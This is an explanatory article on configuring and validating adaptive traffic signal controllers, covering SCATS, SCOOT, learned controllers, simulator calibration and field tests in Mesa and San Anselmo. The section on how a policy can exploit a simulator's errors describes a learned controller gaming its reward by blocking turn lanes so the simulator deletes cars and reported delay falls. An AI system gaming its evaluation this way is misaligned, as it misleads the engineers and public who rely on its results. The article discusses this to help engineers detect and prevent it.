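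SCATS relies on detectors near the stop line and calculates how fully traffic uses each green. McCann, of Dublin City Council, gives the formula in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*:

$$DS=\frac{g-(T-t\,n)}{g}$$

$DS$ is the degree of saturation, $g$ the green time, $n$ the number of vehicles, $T$ the total of the time gaps between them, and $t$ the average gap when the lane carries its maximum flow. If 12 cars pass during a 30-second green, their gaps total 16 seconds, and $t$ is 1 second, then 4 seconds were wasted and $DS$ is 26/30, or 87 percent. SCATS moves green time toward the approach with the highest saturation. In McCann's example, two phases have 56 and 44 percent of the cycle and saturations of 82 and 70 percent. Moving 3 percent of the cycle to the busier phase brings the predicted saturations to 78 and 75 percent.

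People enter most of the following settings in both SCATS and SCOOT. The exceptions are saturation flow, which SCATS estimates automatically, and offsets, which SCOOT calculates from measured traffic.

| Setting | What it fixes | What goes wrong if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle limits | The shortest and longest cycle | A low maximum loses capacity to clearance, and a high one makes red lights long |
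| Split limits | The least and most green for a phase | A low maximum leaves cars behind in every cycle, and a high one lets a stuck detector waste more green |
| Offsets | The delay between greens at neighbouring junctions | Groups of cars arrive on red |
| Detector settings | Where detectors are and, in SCOOT, the driving time to the stop line | The predicted queue forms too early, too late or not at all |
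| Saturation flow | How fast a queue leaves | The green ends with cars still waiting, or continues after they have gone |
| Weights | How much chosen streets, stops or congestion count | Green time goes to streets that the agency did not mean to favour |

Limits on cycle length are partly technical and partly a compromise. At the junction of Main Street and Cross Street, clearance takes 21.6 seconds however long the cycle is. That is 36 percent of a 60-second cycle but 18 percent of a 120-second one, so longer cycles carry more traffic, but they also make people wait longer at red. Hunt and colleagues suggest a lower limit of 30 or 40 seconds, based on safety, crossing times and minimum greens, and an upper limit of 90 to 120 seconds.

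Finding the best cycle time within the limits can take trial and error on site. At Handy Cross, a roundabout in southern England, engineers tried several cycle times in the morning and evening peaks. Traffic Solutions' *SCOOT Validation* (2014) reports that 72 seconds worked best but used all the roundabout's capacity, which left little room to absorb problems elsewhere on the network. Drivers also stopped on hatched markings and blocked the exits.

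There is also no standard formula for maximum green, according to Roads and Maritime Services, then the road agency of New South Wales. In *Traffic Signals in Microsimulation Modelling* (2018), since superseded, the agency told modellers to start from an estimate, run the simulation and adjust, usually up to three times. They were to minimize total delay while keeping delays for minor movements "in a reasonable range" compared with the major ones, and they had to decide what was reasonable.

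Offsets in SCATS depend on hand-entered numbers called biases, which set how much the traffic in each direction counts towards each plan's score. In McCann's example, 1,250 cars an hour are heading into Dublin and 810 are heading out. The inbound plan has a bias of 100 for inbound traffic and zero for outbound, so it scores 125,000. A balanced plan has a bias of 56 for both directions and scores 115,360, so SCATS selects the inbound plan. With the same traffic but a bias of 61 instead of 56, the balanced plan would have scored 125,660 and been selected.

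### Wrong facts about the street

Suppose 20 cars are waiting and SCOOT's model releases one every 2.0 seconds, but in reality one leaves every 2.3 seconds. The model predicts that the queue will clear in 40 seconds, but only 17 cars get through in that time, and the other three join the next queue. A wrong driving time similarly shifts the predicted arrivals. A badly placed detector can cause larger errors. If it is just before the stop line, the first car to stop covers it, and the software can't count the cars behind.

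SCOOT includes some protection against these errors. If cars cover the upstream detector more often than the predicted queue would explain, for example, the model has probably underestimated the queue. But someone still has to stand at the junction and compare the model with the actual traffic. SCOOT engineers call this "validation", although they are calibrating the model. The 1999 Traffic Advisory Leaflet describes it as critical.

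*SCOOT Adaptive Signal Control*, an evaluation that connected the real software to a simulated road, also stresses that switching SCOOT on is not enough. Compared with optimized timings, SCOOT cut delay by 8 percent when traffic was at 70 percent of capacity and by 13 percent at 90 percent. Near full capacity, it barely reduced delay and behaved much like a fixed-time system. Better tuning is therefore unlikely to help much at a junction that has too much traffic.

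Software now does part of this work. SCATS needs no starting value for maximum flow because it keeps a running record of the highest flow at each detector. It also raises an alarm if a day's highest flow is too far below that record. In its version history, *Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique*, SCOOT's developer TRL Software lists the addition of a simplified procedure that shortens validation and a monitoring program that searches for recurring patterns that may indicate poor performance.

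Self-calibration can still go wrong. *Use of SCATS MF to Calibrate SIDRA Saturation Flow* (Nash, Akçelik and colleagues, 2023) discusses using SCATS maximum flows as saturation flows in SIDRA, another traffic program, and includes an appendix of "incongruous" values. If the maximum flow is too high, the ideal gap calculated from it is too small, so the formula makes a full approach look partly empty and SCATS gives it less green time.

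### Priorities inside the configuration

Some SCATS settings that look like technical details favour certain road users. In Dublin, only main-road approaches can trigger a longer cycle. McCann shows a side road at 74 percent saturation beside a main road at 71, where the side road's higher figure influences the split but not the cycle length. Engineers also choose a "stretch" threshold, for example 100 seconds, above which every extra second of cycle time goes to the main road.

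A "calibration factor" scales the saturation that SCATS uses for an approach. A factor of 80 lowers a saturation of 90 percent to 72 percent. An engineer might enter it because the detector reads too high or because the city wants less traffic on that street. The number is the same in both cases, so a later engineer can't tell which reason applied unless someone wrote it down.

SCOOT offers weights for chosen streets and a facility called gating, which holds traffic back on the approaches to a sensitive area when a critical street becomes too full. The Traffic Advisory Leaflet *SCOOT gating* (2000) calls moving queues this way one of gating's most important applications when combined with bus priority. Software can find the signal timings that keep the queue out of the town centre, but the queue then forms on another street, perhaps in front of people's homes.

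### What developers set in a learned controller

The developer of a learned controller chooses what its reward includes, how often it decides, how it scales its observations and which actions it may take. Most of these choices shape training, so changing them later usually means retraining the policy.

Rewards often combine quantities with different units. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) uses this one:

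$$r=-0.7\min\!\Big(\frac{w}{200},1\Big)+0.2\min\!\Big(\frac{v}{20},1\Big)-0.1\min\!\Big(\frac{f}{100},1\Big)$$

Here $w$ is waiting time in seconds, $v$ is speed in metres per second and $f$ is fuel in millilitres. The priorities depend as much on the divisors as on the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With this formula, an extra metre per second is worth 2.9 seconds less waiting. The accompanying text gives a divisor of 15 for speed instead of 20, which would raise this to 3.8 seconds. For fuel, it gives 50 instead of 100, which would double fuel's importance. The waiting penalty is capped and stops growing once $w$ reaches 200 seconds, so the reward gives no direct reason to stop a 200-second wait from reaching 400.

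*A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* reported in 2019 that minor differences in reward weights could change the results dramatically, and that there was no principled way to choose them. A simpler reward does not necessarily help. In *OracleTSC* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to control signals with queue length as its only reward. Queues rose and fell mainly with the number of arriving cars, so the reward was a poor measure of whether a particular choice of green had been good. The researchers varied the learning rate and other training settings, but the policy either collapsed or barely improved.

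How a developer counts delay can also favour one street. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes seven simulated junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta. Each junction's reward excludes delay from earlier junctions, because main-road drivers would otherwise arrive with large accumulated delays and the policy would favour them over side-street drivers. An engineer told only that the system aims to "minimize total delay" would not know which version the developer had chosen.

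Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of such choices in *Sim2Signal*. They trained policies in one simulator and tested them in a second that stood in for the street, on ten road networks based on five real places. They changed one condition at a time, which makes causes easier to separate than in a street trial. But the test traffic was also simulated and included no pedestrians.

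Delays in signal changes reduced performance the most. The policies made a decision every 10 seconds, and the researchers delayed each signal change by 20 to 60 seconds, as happens where a countdown precedes a change. With such a delay, a light may turn green for a queue that has already cleared. Training with the delay helped only a little if the policy still acted on current traffic. Predicting traffic at the time the change would take effect recovered most of the lost performance, even when the method assumed a 20-second delay and the true delay was longer.

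Observation scaling causes an error that is harder to notice. Developers commonly divide vehicle counts by a maximum so that the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy was trained with detectors covering 100 metres of each lane, enough for 14 queued cars. If the street's detectors cover only 50 metres, they count at most seven cars, so a lane with a 100-metre queue appears half full. Among the observation faults that Al Rafi and colleagues tested, shorter detection zones did the most harm. Failed sensors did the least, but even the best remedy for them often left the controller performing worse than it did with no remedy.

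Restricting the policy's permitted actions caused one of the smallest performance losses. The researchers applied US phase rules that, in some versions, forbade about 43 percent of the changes the policy had been free to make in training. When the policy requested a forbidden change, the current green stayed on. A simple filter that replaced each forbidden request with the policy's best permitted one reduced the loss.

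Training also has to discourage a policy from changing phase too often. At Main Street, each change takes 5.4 seconds of yellow and red clearance, so a policy that changed at every 10-second decision would spend more than half its time in clearance. *Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows only two actions, keeping the current phase or moving to the next one, and penalizes moving. The lights change too often if the penalty is too small, and the side road is kept waiting if it is too large.

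Not every setting needs careful tuning. *SelectLight* (2026) uses a simulated network in Lianyungang, China, to test a learned program that chooses among signal plans calculated by other software. When the researchers varied how far ahead the plans extended, from 60 to 150 seconds, average travel time stayed between 282.6 and 283.7 seconds, a smaller difference than the usual variation between runs. A developer could leave this setting alone and spend the time on the reward.

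### How engineers keep timings up to date

FHWA lists calls and emails from the public among the most common reasons for an agency to review a junction. The engineer should visit at the same time of day and on the same type of day as the reported problem, and bring the timing records and traffic counts. After inspecting the equipment, the engineer compares the controller's settings with those on file, and current traffic with the earlier counts.

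If traffic has changed, the engineer has to judge whether the change will last. Roadworks may justify new timings now and another visit when they finish. The remedy also depends on congestion. If queues clear during each green, the engineer adjusts the split and offset, then reviews the cycle length. Otherwise, the main task is to stop queues from blocking turning lanes or other junctions. FHWA suggests cutting the green for side streets, as a last resort, to limit how many cars enter a congested main road.

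Complaints are useful evidence, but an agency that relies on them will hear more about some delays than others. Drivers notice when an empty street has a green light, but they may not know that a pedestrian is still entitled to finish crossing. A pedestrian who gets tired of waiting and crosses on red is unlikely to call the city.

High-resolution signal data can fill part of this gap. They include the time of each event at a junction, such as a light turning green or a car reaching a detector, often to a tenth of a second. Software can use these records to calculate the share of cars that arrive on green, which helps in checking offsets. It can also find phases that repeatedly end with cars still waiting, which suggests that the split is too short.

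Main Roads WA's *Signal Data Information for Modelling*, a guide from Western Australia's road agency, describes a SCATS event log that also records when a pedestrian presses the button and when the walk signal starts. The time between the two is how long the first person waited. The log does not show how many people were waiting, so someone has to count them or install a sensor that can.

Periodic retiming catches gradual changes that nobody reports. Agencies may need to retime ordinary signals every three to five years, according to a National Academies report on adaptive control. The 1999 Traffic Advisory Leaflet estimates that fixed-time plans lose about 3 percent of their effectiveness a year. It also cites an estimate that updating all of Toronto's fixed-time plans would take 30 person-years.

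Those figures are good evidence that automation can replace a lot of expert labour. SCOOT adjusts to a gradual rise in traffic without anyone preparing a new plan, and the leaflet says it does not need an operator's full-time attention. Engineers still handle mainly the setup, faults, and changes that the detectors cannot measure. In Dublin, software automatically opens many of the fault reports from SCATS alarms, while operators and members of the public report other faults.

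### Two plans for the same hour

Suppose that an engineer has two timing plans for a junction. In one busy hour, they would produce these average delays:

| Group | Number | Plan A, each | Plan B, each | Plan A, total | Plan B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road vehicles | 1,800 | 20 s | 25 s | 36,000 s | 45,000 s |
| Side-road vehicles | 200 | 70 s | 40 s | 14,000 s | 8,000 s |
| Pedestrians | 150 | 60 s | 35 s | 9,000 s | 5,250 s |

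Plan A is better for vehicles as a whole, with 50,000 seconds of delay against 53,000. Plan B saves pedestrians 3,750 seconds. Let $w$ be the value of a pedestrian's second compared with a vehicle's second. Plan B has the lower total when

$$53{,}000+5{,}250w<50{,}000+9{,}000w,\qquad\text{that is, when } w>\frac{3{,}000}{3{,}750}=0.8$$

So the engineer can measure every delay correctly and still not know which plan to use. Other reasonable rules also disagree:

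| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count vehicles only | 50,000 | 53,000 | A |
| Count a pedestrian the same as a vehicle | 59,000 | 58,250 | B |
| Count every person equally, with 1.5 people per vehicle | 84,000 | 84,750 | A |
| Minimize the longest average wait of any group | 70 | 40 | B |
| Count vehicles only, but square each delay | 1,700,000 | 1,445,000 | B |

The third rule resembles the reward in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), which counts delayed people, including bus passengers, instead of vehicles. Here, counting people favours Plan A rather than pedestrians, because cars carry more than one person on average. The result would reverse with fewer than 1.25 people per vehicle. The paper's reward also counts vehicle occupants as delayed only below 5 kilometres per hour, so it ignores passengers on a bus moving at 6.

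Squaring delays penalizes one 70-second wait more than several shorter waits with the same total. The shape of the penalty can therefore change which option scores best, even when pedestrian delay is given no weight. For simplicity, the table assumes that everyone in a group waits exactly the average time. *DeCoR* (2026) goes further, using separate terms for vehicles and pedestrians and penalties that grow exponentially to discourage extreme waits.

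### What an optimiser can find

Once somebody has chosen a rule, software can search for the best timings under it. In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a controller that imitates the published principles of SCOOT and SCATS, whose exact code is secret, and tested it on five simulated junctions in Esslingen, Germany. They used an optimiser to find the technical parameters, such as how strongly green times respond to a difference in saturation, that would minimise average delay. The researchers chose that goal, and the optimiser could not assess whether it was the right one.

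They then judged the results by four definitions of fairness: equal delays, the smallest maximum delay, the lowest total travel time and the lowest average delay. One modified controller, which took account of how long opposing traffic had been waiting, improved on the ordinary version by all four definitions. It cut average delay from 127 to 114 seconds and let 2.8 percent more vehicles through. Another modification, which brought the green forward for drivers who had just missed it, did slightly better on equality and maximum delay but did not reduce average delay. Maximum delays varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance.

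The successful version also shows how hard it can be to judge whether signals have become fairer. Median delay fell from 138 to 129 seconds for drivers from side roads and from 115 to 98 seconds for those from the main road. The gap between the two groups grew from 22 to 31 seconds, yet Riehl and colleagues conclude from other measures that discrimination against side roads fell.

Better software can make some choices unnecessary. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned controller cut waits for both drivers and pedestrians in simulation. At twice the base level of demand, vehicle waits fell from 42.6 seconds under fixed signals to 20.5, and pedestrian waits fell from 6 seconds to 2. If an optimiser found a Plan C that was better than A and B for all three groups, the agency would not have to choose between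 A and B. It should look for such a plan before it debates weights. Eventually, though, no further change will help every group, and giving one group more green time will take it from another.

Expert knowledge is most useful for the technical part of tuning, which software can increasingly do. A signal engineer knows better than a councillor whether 2.0 or 2.3 seconds is right for a queue, but has no similar advantage in deciding whether $w$ should be 0.7 or 0.9. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, 2020) compared rewards based on speed, queues, stopped time and other quantities by the total waiting time each produced at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester. A developer can use such a test to find which reward leads to the least waiting, but someone must first decide that total waiting is what matters.

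### Who should choose the weights

One reason to have an authorised person set these weights is that they take time from some people and give it to others. Residents can challenge a council's decision or vote against the councillors who made it, but they can do neither if a developer chose the weight and left it in the code. Kwesiga and colleagues' reward, for example, gives pedestrians a weight of zero, which is acceptable in an experiment with no pedestrians but would be a policy decision in a city.

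Two official guidance documents leave room for such a decision, and neither supplies a value of $w$. The Traffic Advisory Leaflet *General Principles of Traffic Control by Light Signals* (2006) says that signals should separate conflicting traffic in a "safe, efficient and equitable manner", and it counts pedestrians as traffic. FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* provides sample goals, such as pedestrian mobility and environmental objectives, for agencies to select and adapt, and it lists elected officials among its intended readers.

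A council could instead fix the weights once and leave the rest to software. If it set $w$ to 1 for the whole city, Plan B would be better at the example junction whenever more than 120 pedestrians crossed in the hour, assuming the delays per person stayed the same. Software could use B during the day and A at night without human input. The public could see the value of $w$, and the same rule would apply in rich and poor neighbourhoods, which is hard to guarantee when several engineers use their own judgement.

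This strong reply undermines the idea that policy choices require constant human attention. Someone with authority must make those choices, but a council does not need to exercise that authority every day or at every junction, and the person who holds it does not have to be a traffic expert.

Few councillors would know what a weight of 0.8 means until they saw that it could decide whether pedestrians wait 35 seconds or 60, so someone has to work out those consequences for real junctions before the vote. Al Rafi and colleagues tested a possible shortcut, in which software estimated hidden weights from an overall score for each trial run and then retrained the policy. It was the only one of three methods that improved on the original policy, partly because it could keep that policy if it found nothing better. A council could in principle score outcomes instead of choosing weights, but in the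 experiment the scores came from a formula the researchers had already written, so the software recovered the priorities built into that formula.

A fixed weight can also have effects that the council did not foresee. For example, 150 people might use the crossing under Plan B until a nearby shop closes and the number drops to 110. The software would then switch to Plan A, as the council's rule requires, and their average wait would rise to 60 seconds. Some of them might then stop walking there, which would make Plan A look even better, although the council may have wanted more people to walk.

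The council could prevent this particular outcome by also limiting the average pedestrian wait to 45 seconds. The software would then have to reject Plan A whatever the value of $w$. Councillors could review the weight and the limit every few years, using a list of the junctions where the limit had changed the result and the extra delay it had caused for drivers.

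## Validation: showing that a system works on the street

Even when an engineer correctly enters every weight and limit that a council has chosen, the signals may still not do what the council wanted. Agencies therefore check a new system in two ways. Gettman, Fok and colleagues (2013) call these verification and validation in *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, an FHWA guide. In verification, the agency inspects the system to confirm that it has the features the agency ordered, and in validation, the agency measures whether the system achieves its objectives.

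A contract might require a controller that can change the splits in every cycle and never cuts a minimum green short. An engineer can verify both from an afternoon's log. But if the city bought the controller so that drivers could leave a shopping centre without waiting through two red lights, someone also has to measure how long they wait.

Evidence for validation can come from simulation, an open-loop test, a limited launch, an on-off comparison and long-term monitoring, usually in that order. Simulations and open-loop tests come first because they put no drivers at risk, but they leave out the most about what happens on the street.

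### Calibrating the simulator

A developer can test a controller in a simulator on thousands of hours of traffic before changing anything on the road, but the results are only as good as the simulated traffic. Microsimulation models each vehicle separately. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* treats assumptions about driver behaviour, including the range of speeds and how closely cars follow one another, as a key component of microsimulation.

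In TxDOT's *13.5 Calibration*, the modeller decides which parameters to adjust and which to leave alone, then separates those that affect the whole network from those that affect one street. With the simulator CORSIM, the modeller matches the capacity of bottlenecks first, then traffic volumes, and finally speeds, travel times and queues. Solving one problem often exposes another elsewhere. TxDOT does not accept default parameters as calibrated, and Kwesiga and colleagues used defaults for their imaginary junction.

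To compare simulated and counted traffic, modellers often use the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers:

$$\text{GEH}=\sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

$M$ is the modelled flow and $C$ the counted flow, both in vehicles per hour. If the model sends 1,100 vehicles down a lane where a detector counted 1,000, the statistic is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 100^2}{2{,}100}}\approx 3.1$$

In Texas, a value below 3 is acceptable, one from 3 to 5 is acceptable only on local roads, and one above 5 is unacceptable. The example would therefore pass on a city street but fail on a state highway. TxDOT asks for values below 3 on all state road segments and ramps in the calibration area, and below 5 on at least 85 percent of local segments.

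The formula tolerates larger percentage errors where traffic is light. A 10 percent error gives a statistic of about 1.0 at 100 vehicles an hour and 4.4 at 2,000. The result also depends on whether the modeller counts vehicles per lane or in total. TxDOT uses flows per lane, so if the 1,000 vehicles were spread evenly over two lanes, the comparison would be between 550 and 500, and the statistic would fall to 2.2.

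A good GEH value, which means that simulated and observed traffic counts match closely, is weak evidence about delay. The modeller feeds traffic counts into the simulator, so below capacity the same counts should come out even if the queues are wrong. The older federal criteria, from 2004, also cover travel times, but they allow an error of 15 percent or one minute, whichever is larger. On a three-minute drive, a simulator could be wrong by a minute and still pass, while the controller being tested might save only ten seconds.

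Federal guidance has since moved away from GEH. Noblis' *TAT Volume III* (2019), the update of FHWA's microsimulation guide, set out to replace all subjective criteria with statistical ones and to make calibration "potentially automatable". The modeller now groups days with similar conditions, picks one real day to represent each group and compares the simulation with that day. At least 95 percent of the simulated values must lie within two standard deviations of the observed ones, and about two-thirds within one. Two further criteria limit the average error and any consistent over- or underestimation. TxDOT's *Calibration Criteria Calculations Example* recommends at least 100 days of data for the grouping alone. TxDOT requires the 2019 criteria for projects that need FHWA approval and still permits the 2004 ones for others.

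After calibration, the modeller tests the simulator on data that was not used to adjust it. Modellers also call this "validation", but it shows only that the simulator resembles the street. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *TEOpS 16 20* warns that if a model cannot reproduce existing traffic, analyses of other scenarios are "highly suspect", and it calls for peer review before anyone models them. But a simulator that reproduces traffic under the old signals may still be wrong about traffic under the new ones, because a new controller can create queues and gaps that never occurred while the modeller was collecting data.

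### How a policy can exploit a simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more serious because training favours whatever scores well, including actions that score well only by mistake. If $J(\pi)$ is how well policy $\pi$ would perform on the street and $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy, training maximizes the sum

$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+e(\pi)$$

Suppose 100 timing plans would work equally well on the street, but the simulator's estimate of each plan's average delay has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. The plan that looks best will, on average, appear 7.5 seconds better than it is. If an engineer tries only three plans, the average exaggeration falls to 2.5 seconds. Reinforcement learning tries far more than 100 variations.

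Some simulator errors are also easy for a learned policy to exploit systematically. TxDOT's list of settings for the simulator Vissim includes a maximum time that a car can wait to change lanes, after which the program removes it from the road. A policy rewarded for reducing total delay could learn to build a queue that blocks drivers from reaching their turn lane, because each removed car stops adding to the delay, even though on a real street it would still be there.

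In *The Real Deal*, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) reviewed the obstacles to moving learned signal controllers out of simulation. They knew of no city that had deployed one. They named four engineering problems: unreliable detection, unreliable communication between junctions, the need to comply with rules and explain decisions, and the variety of road users. Many simulations avoid all four by giving the policy perfect counts of identical cars. A learned policy has since set speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee, so learned traffic control is no longer confined to the laboratory.

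Researchers call the difference between simulator and street the "reality gap". Chen and colleagues describe domain randomization, a remedy that varies the simulated sensors and controls during training. The same idea can apply to drivers. If cars leave a queue every 2.0 seconds in one run, every 2.3 in another and every 2.6 in a third, the policy can't rely on a single wrong value. Other methods adapt the policy to data from the street, train it to imitate behaviour seen there, or improve the simulator. Chen and colleagues caution that much of this work comes from robotics, where the surroundings are usually more controlled than a road junction.

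Testing a policy in a second simulator is an easy check, since a policy that relies on an error in one simulator will probably do worse in another. Al Rafi and colleagues tested this way, and their remedy for delayed signal changes suggests that developers can close some of the gap between simulation and the street before a street test. But both simulators can leave out the same thing, such as pedestrians.

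### Open-loop tests and limited launches

In an open-loop test, the new controller receives live data while the old one continues to run the signals. Engineers record what the new controller would have done, so they can check whether it handles missing readings, responds in time, requests forbidden phase changes or switches back and forth erratically. They can also give the log to a signal engineer, who may spot a decision that would keep side-road traffic waiting throughout the school run.

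The log cannot show what would have happened to traffic if the policy had controlled the signals. Suppose the policy would end Main Street's green after 20 seconds, but the existing plan continues it to 28.6 seconds. The policy then observes a Cross Street queue that it would already have started to clear, and it may select the same change again. From that point, every observation is affected by the existing plan's timing. Estimating the delay the policy would have caused requires a simulator, so the estimate is again subject to the simulator's errors.

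In a limited launch, the controller runs real signals at one junction or for a few hours a day, with staff ready to restore the old plan. Drivers and pedestrians respond to its decisions for the first time. Engineers can also test how the system handles failures by disconnecting a detector or a communications link on a quiet morning and watching whether the junction returns to a sensible plan. Gettman and colleagues consider such tests essential because some adaptive systems respond to a failure by holding one phase for a long time or sending the signals into flashing operation.

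A small launch can miss rare events and effects elsewhere on the road network. If the controller sends cars through one junction faster, the queue may form at the next. A two-week launch in June also doesn't test the controller in snow, in school traffic or on the last weekend before Christmas. Gettman and colleagues suggest staging incidents with traffic cones or agency vehicles, but this delays real drivers, and agencies may refuse to do it.

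### Switching the system on and off in Mesa

Studies of adaptive control usually measure traffic before and after installation, often months apart, so a new shop or a change of season can look like an effect of the signals. The old timings also become less suitable in the meantime, which makes late "after" measurements look better. An on-off comparison reduces these problems by alternating between the old timings and adaptive control over the same weeks.

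FHWA tested the method in Mesa, Arizona, where the adaptive system SCATS had already run for more than a year near a large shopping mall. Between September and December 2012, the city alternated between SCATS and its ordinary coordinated plans, using each for periods of randomized length. Gettman and colleagues report in their summary that SCATS was off for about 30 days, but their counts by day of the week add up to 45 days off and 56 days on.

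The city wanted fair access to and from the mall and a smooth "pipeline" along Power Road to the US 60 freeway. The researchers measured progress in four ways. Drivers with GPS phones followed eight routes. Bluetooth readers at three junctions recorded when the same device passed two of them. Rubber tubes across the road counted vehicles at four places, and controllers at five junctions logged signal and detector activity.

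The measures included the platoon ratio, which shows whether cars arrive on green more often than they would by chance. The ratio is $P\times C/g$, where $P$ is the share of cars that arrive on green, $C$ is the cycle length and $g$ is the green time. If the light is green for 40 percent of the cycle and 40 percent of cars arrive on green, the ratio is 1, so coordination has not increased arrivals on green. Buffer time measures reliability as the extra time a driver must allow, beyond the average trip time, to be on time in 95 percent of cases. If the average trip takes 20 minutes and the driver must allow 28, the buffer is eight minutes.

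| Objective | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fair access | Share of each green during which cars occupy the detector | Acceptable under both |
| Smooth flow on Power Road | Stops per mile, arrivals on green | Poor under both |
| Reliable travel times | Buffer time | Mixed, with coordinated plans better on several routes |
| Throughput | Time for a set number of vehicles to pass | SCATS faster at five of eight measuring points, little difference at three |

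Average travel times differed little. In the GPS runs, SCATS was slower on seven routes, by 2 to 16 seconds, and 20 seconds faster on the eighth. Drivers on Power Road stopped between 2.0 and 2.5 times per mile under either kind of control. Around noon on weekdays, the share of northbound cars arriving on green at the main junction was 19 percentage points lower under SCATS. But the adaptive system relieved turning traffic. Around noon on weekends, cars in one left-turn lane occupied a much smaller share of their green time than under the fixed splits, which suggests they had more time to get through.

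The two systems tied in a simple comparison, but both failed validation because neither provided the smooth flow that the city wanted. If both had provided it, the tie would have been no reason to call the adaptive system a failure.

SCATS showed its clearest advantage in throughput, but this result needs careful interpretation. At one point on Power Road, 3,000 northbound vehicles took three hours to pass under coordination and about nine minutes less under SCATS. Gettman and colleagues attribute this to small adjustments of the splits. However, unless long queues are waiting, the number of cars that pass in three hours depends mainly on how many arrive. The comparison used only eight days between late November and early December, beside a shopping mall, so a difference in the number of shoppers is a plausible alternative explanation. The researchers found no significant difference in daily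 traffic patterns between the two conditions, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Field conditions also damaged the data. Street sweepers destroyed some of the counting tubes, and complete signal records exist for only two periods of about two weeks. From November 23 to 26, a hardware fault stopped the adaptive system, SCATS, so each junction ran without coordination. The first day was Black Friday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. The test calendar still marked the system as on, so anyone who relied on the calendar alone would have wrongly attributed those days' traffic results to SCATS.

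Measured travel times also depend on where the measurement starts and ends. The Bluetooth readers often registered cars before the cars had crossed the last junction, and the Bluetooth times for Power Road were about a minute shorter than the GPS times. A controller can also appear to speed up a route by holding cars at the entrance. Gettman and colleagues therefore advise starting each timed run upstream of the first queue.

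### How many days a test needs

Delay varies from day to day even when the signals do not change. A test needs enough days to separate the controller's effect from that variation. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of average daily delay and $\delta$ is the change the agency wants to detect, the number of days needed in each condition is roughly

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the controller has no effect. The value 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of size $\delta$. With a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the formula gives:

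| Change in average delay | Days in each condition |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | about 23 |
| 4 seconds | about 35 |
| 2 seconds | about 141 |
| 1 second | about 565 |

Detecting a change half as large takes a test four times as long. An agency that can detect a 4-second change in ten weeks needs more than nine months to detect a 2-second change, and by then traffic may have changed in other ways. Measuring more cars per day does not solve the problem, because it makes each daily average more precise without removing the differences between days.

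The formula assumes that days are independent, but a wet Tuesday often follows a wet Monday. If each day's delay has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, and the agency runs one long block of each condition, it needs about 65 days per block instead of 35. Frequent switching makes use of this similarity between days. If the agency pairs each "on" day with a similar "off" day in the same week, and their delays have a correlation of 0.5, it needs only about 18 pairs to detect a change of 4 seconds. One of the Mesa comparisons lost much of this benefit because it compared 12 adaptive days with the six coordinated days that followed.

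The Mesa GPS runs covered only eight days. If the days were evenly divided and average travel times varied by 6 seconds from day to day, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 12 seconds or more. Six of the eight differences it found were smaller than that.

Testing many outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. The researchers compared buffer times on eight routes at three times of day, a total of 24 comparisons. If the system had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 71 percent chance that at least one appeared significant at the 5 percent level. An agency can avoid this by naming its main measure before the test and treating the others as tentative evidence.

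Crashes are too rare to test a controller's safety at one junction. Suppose a junction has eight crashes a year and a new controller would reduce them to six. Detecting that difference would take about 27 years of data with each controller. Evidence about safety therefore has to come from data pooled across many junctions, from near misses and red-light running, or from fixed limits that prevent dangerous timings whatever the controller learns.

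### A 30 percent reduction in San Anselmo

San Anselmo, a town north of San Francisco, installed an AI-assisted controller in August 2025 at the Hub, where three main roads meet. Cameras track cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. The controller simulates traffic up to ten times a second and chooses the most effective timing from a set of permitted plans. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that the controller reduced time spent at the junction by about 30 percent and saved drivers a combined 91 hours, but it gives no baseline, test dates or comparison junction.

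Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* reports that waiting times fell by more than 30 percent at peak hours, according to an initial analysis by the vendor, Roundabout Technologies. The town's assistant public works director called the data imperfect and said the town was repeating its traffic study to make the comparison "apples to apples". In KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, the public works director gave a lower figure, about 25 percent between 4 and 6 p.m.

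The same director put the saving at more than 90 hours a day for 65,000 vehicles, or about 5 seconds per vehicle. If that were a 30 percent reduction, drivers would previously have spent only about 17 seconds at the junction, but he told KTVU that delays were usually a few minutes. The percentage and the hours therefore probably describe different times of day, so the 30 percent cannot be assumed to hold for all 65,000 vehicles.

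This evidence shows that the system ran at a busy junction and that traffic there probably moved faster at peak times afterwards. A before-and-after comparison at one place cannot show how much of the change came from the controller, and it gives little basis for predicting the gain in another town. The published results cover drivers' time but not how long pedestrians waited.

An on-off test could quickly show whether the system saves time. If the standard deviation is 6 seconds, detecting a 5-second saving would take about 23 days with the system on and 23 with it off, or less than seven weeks in all.

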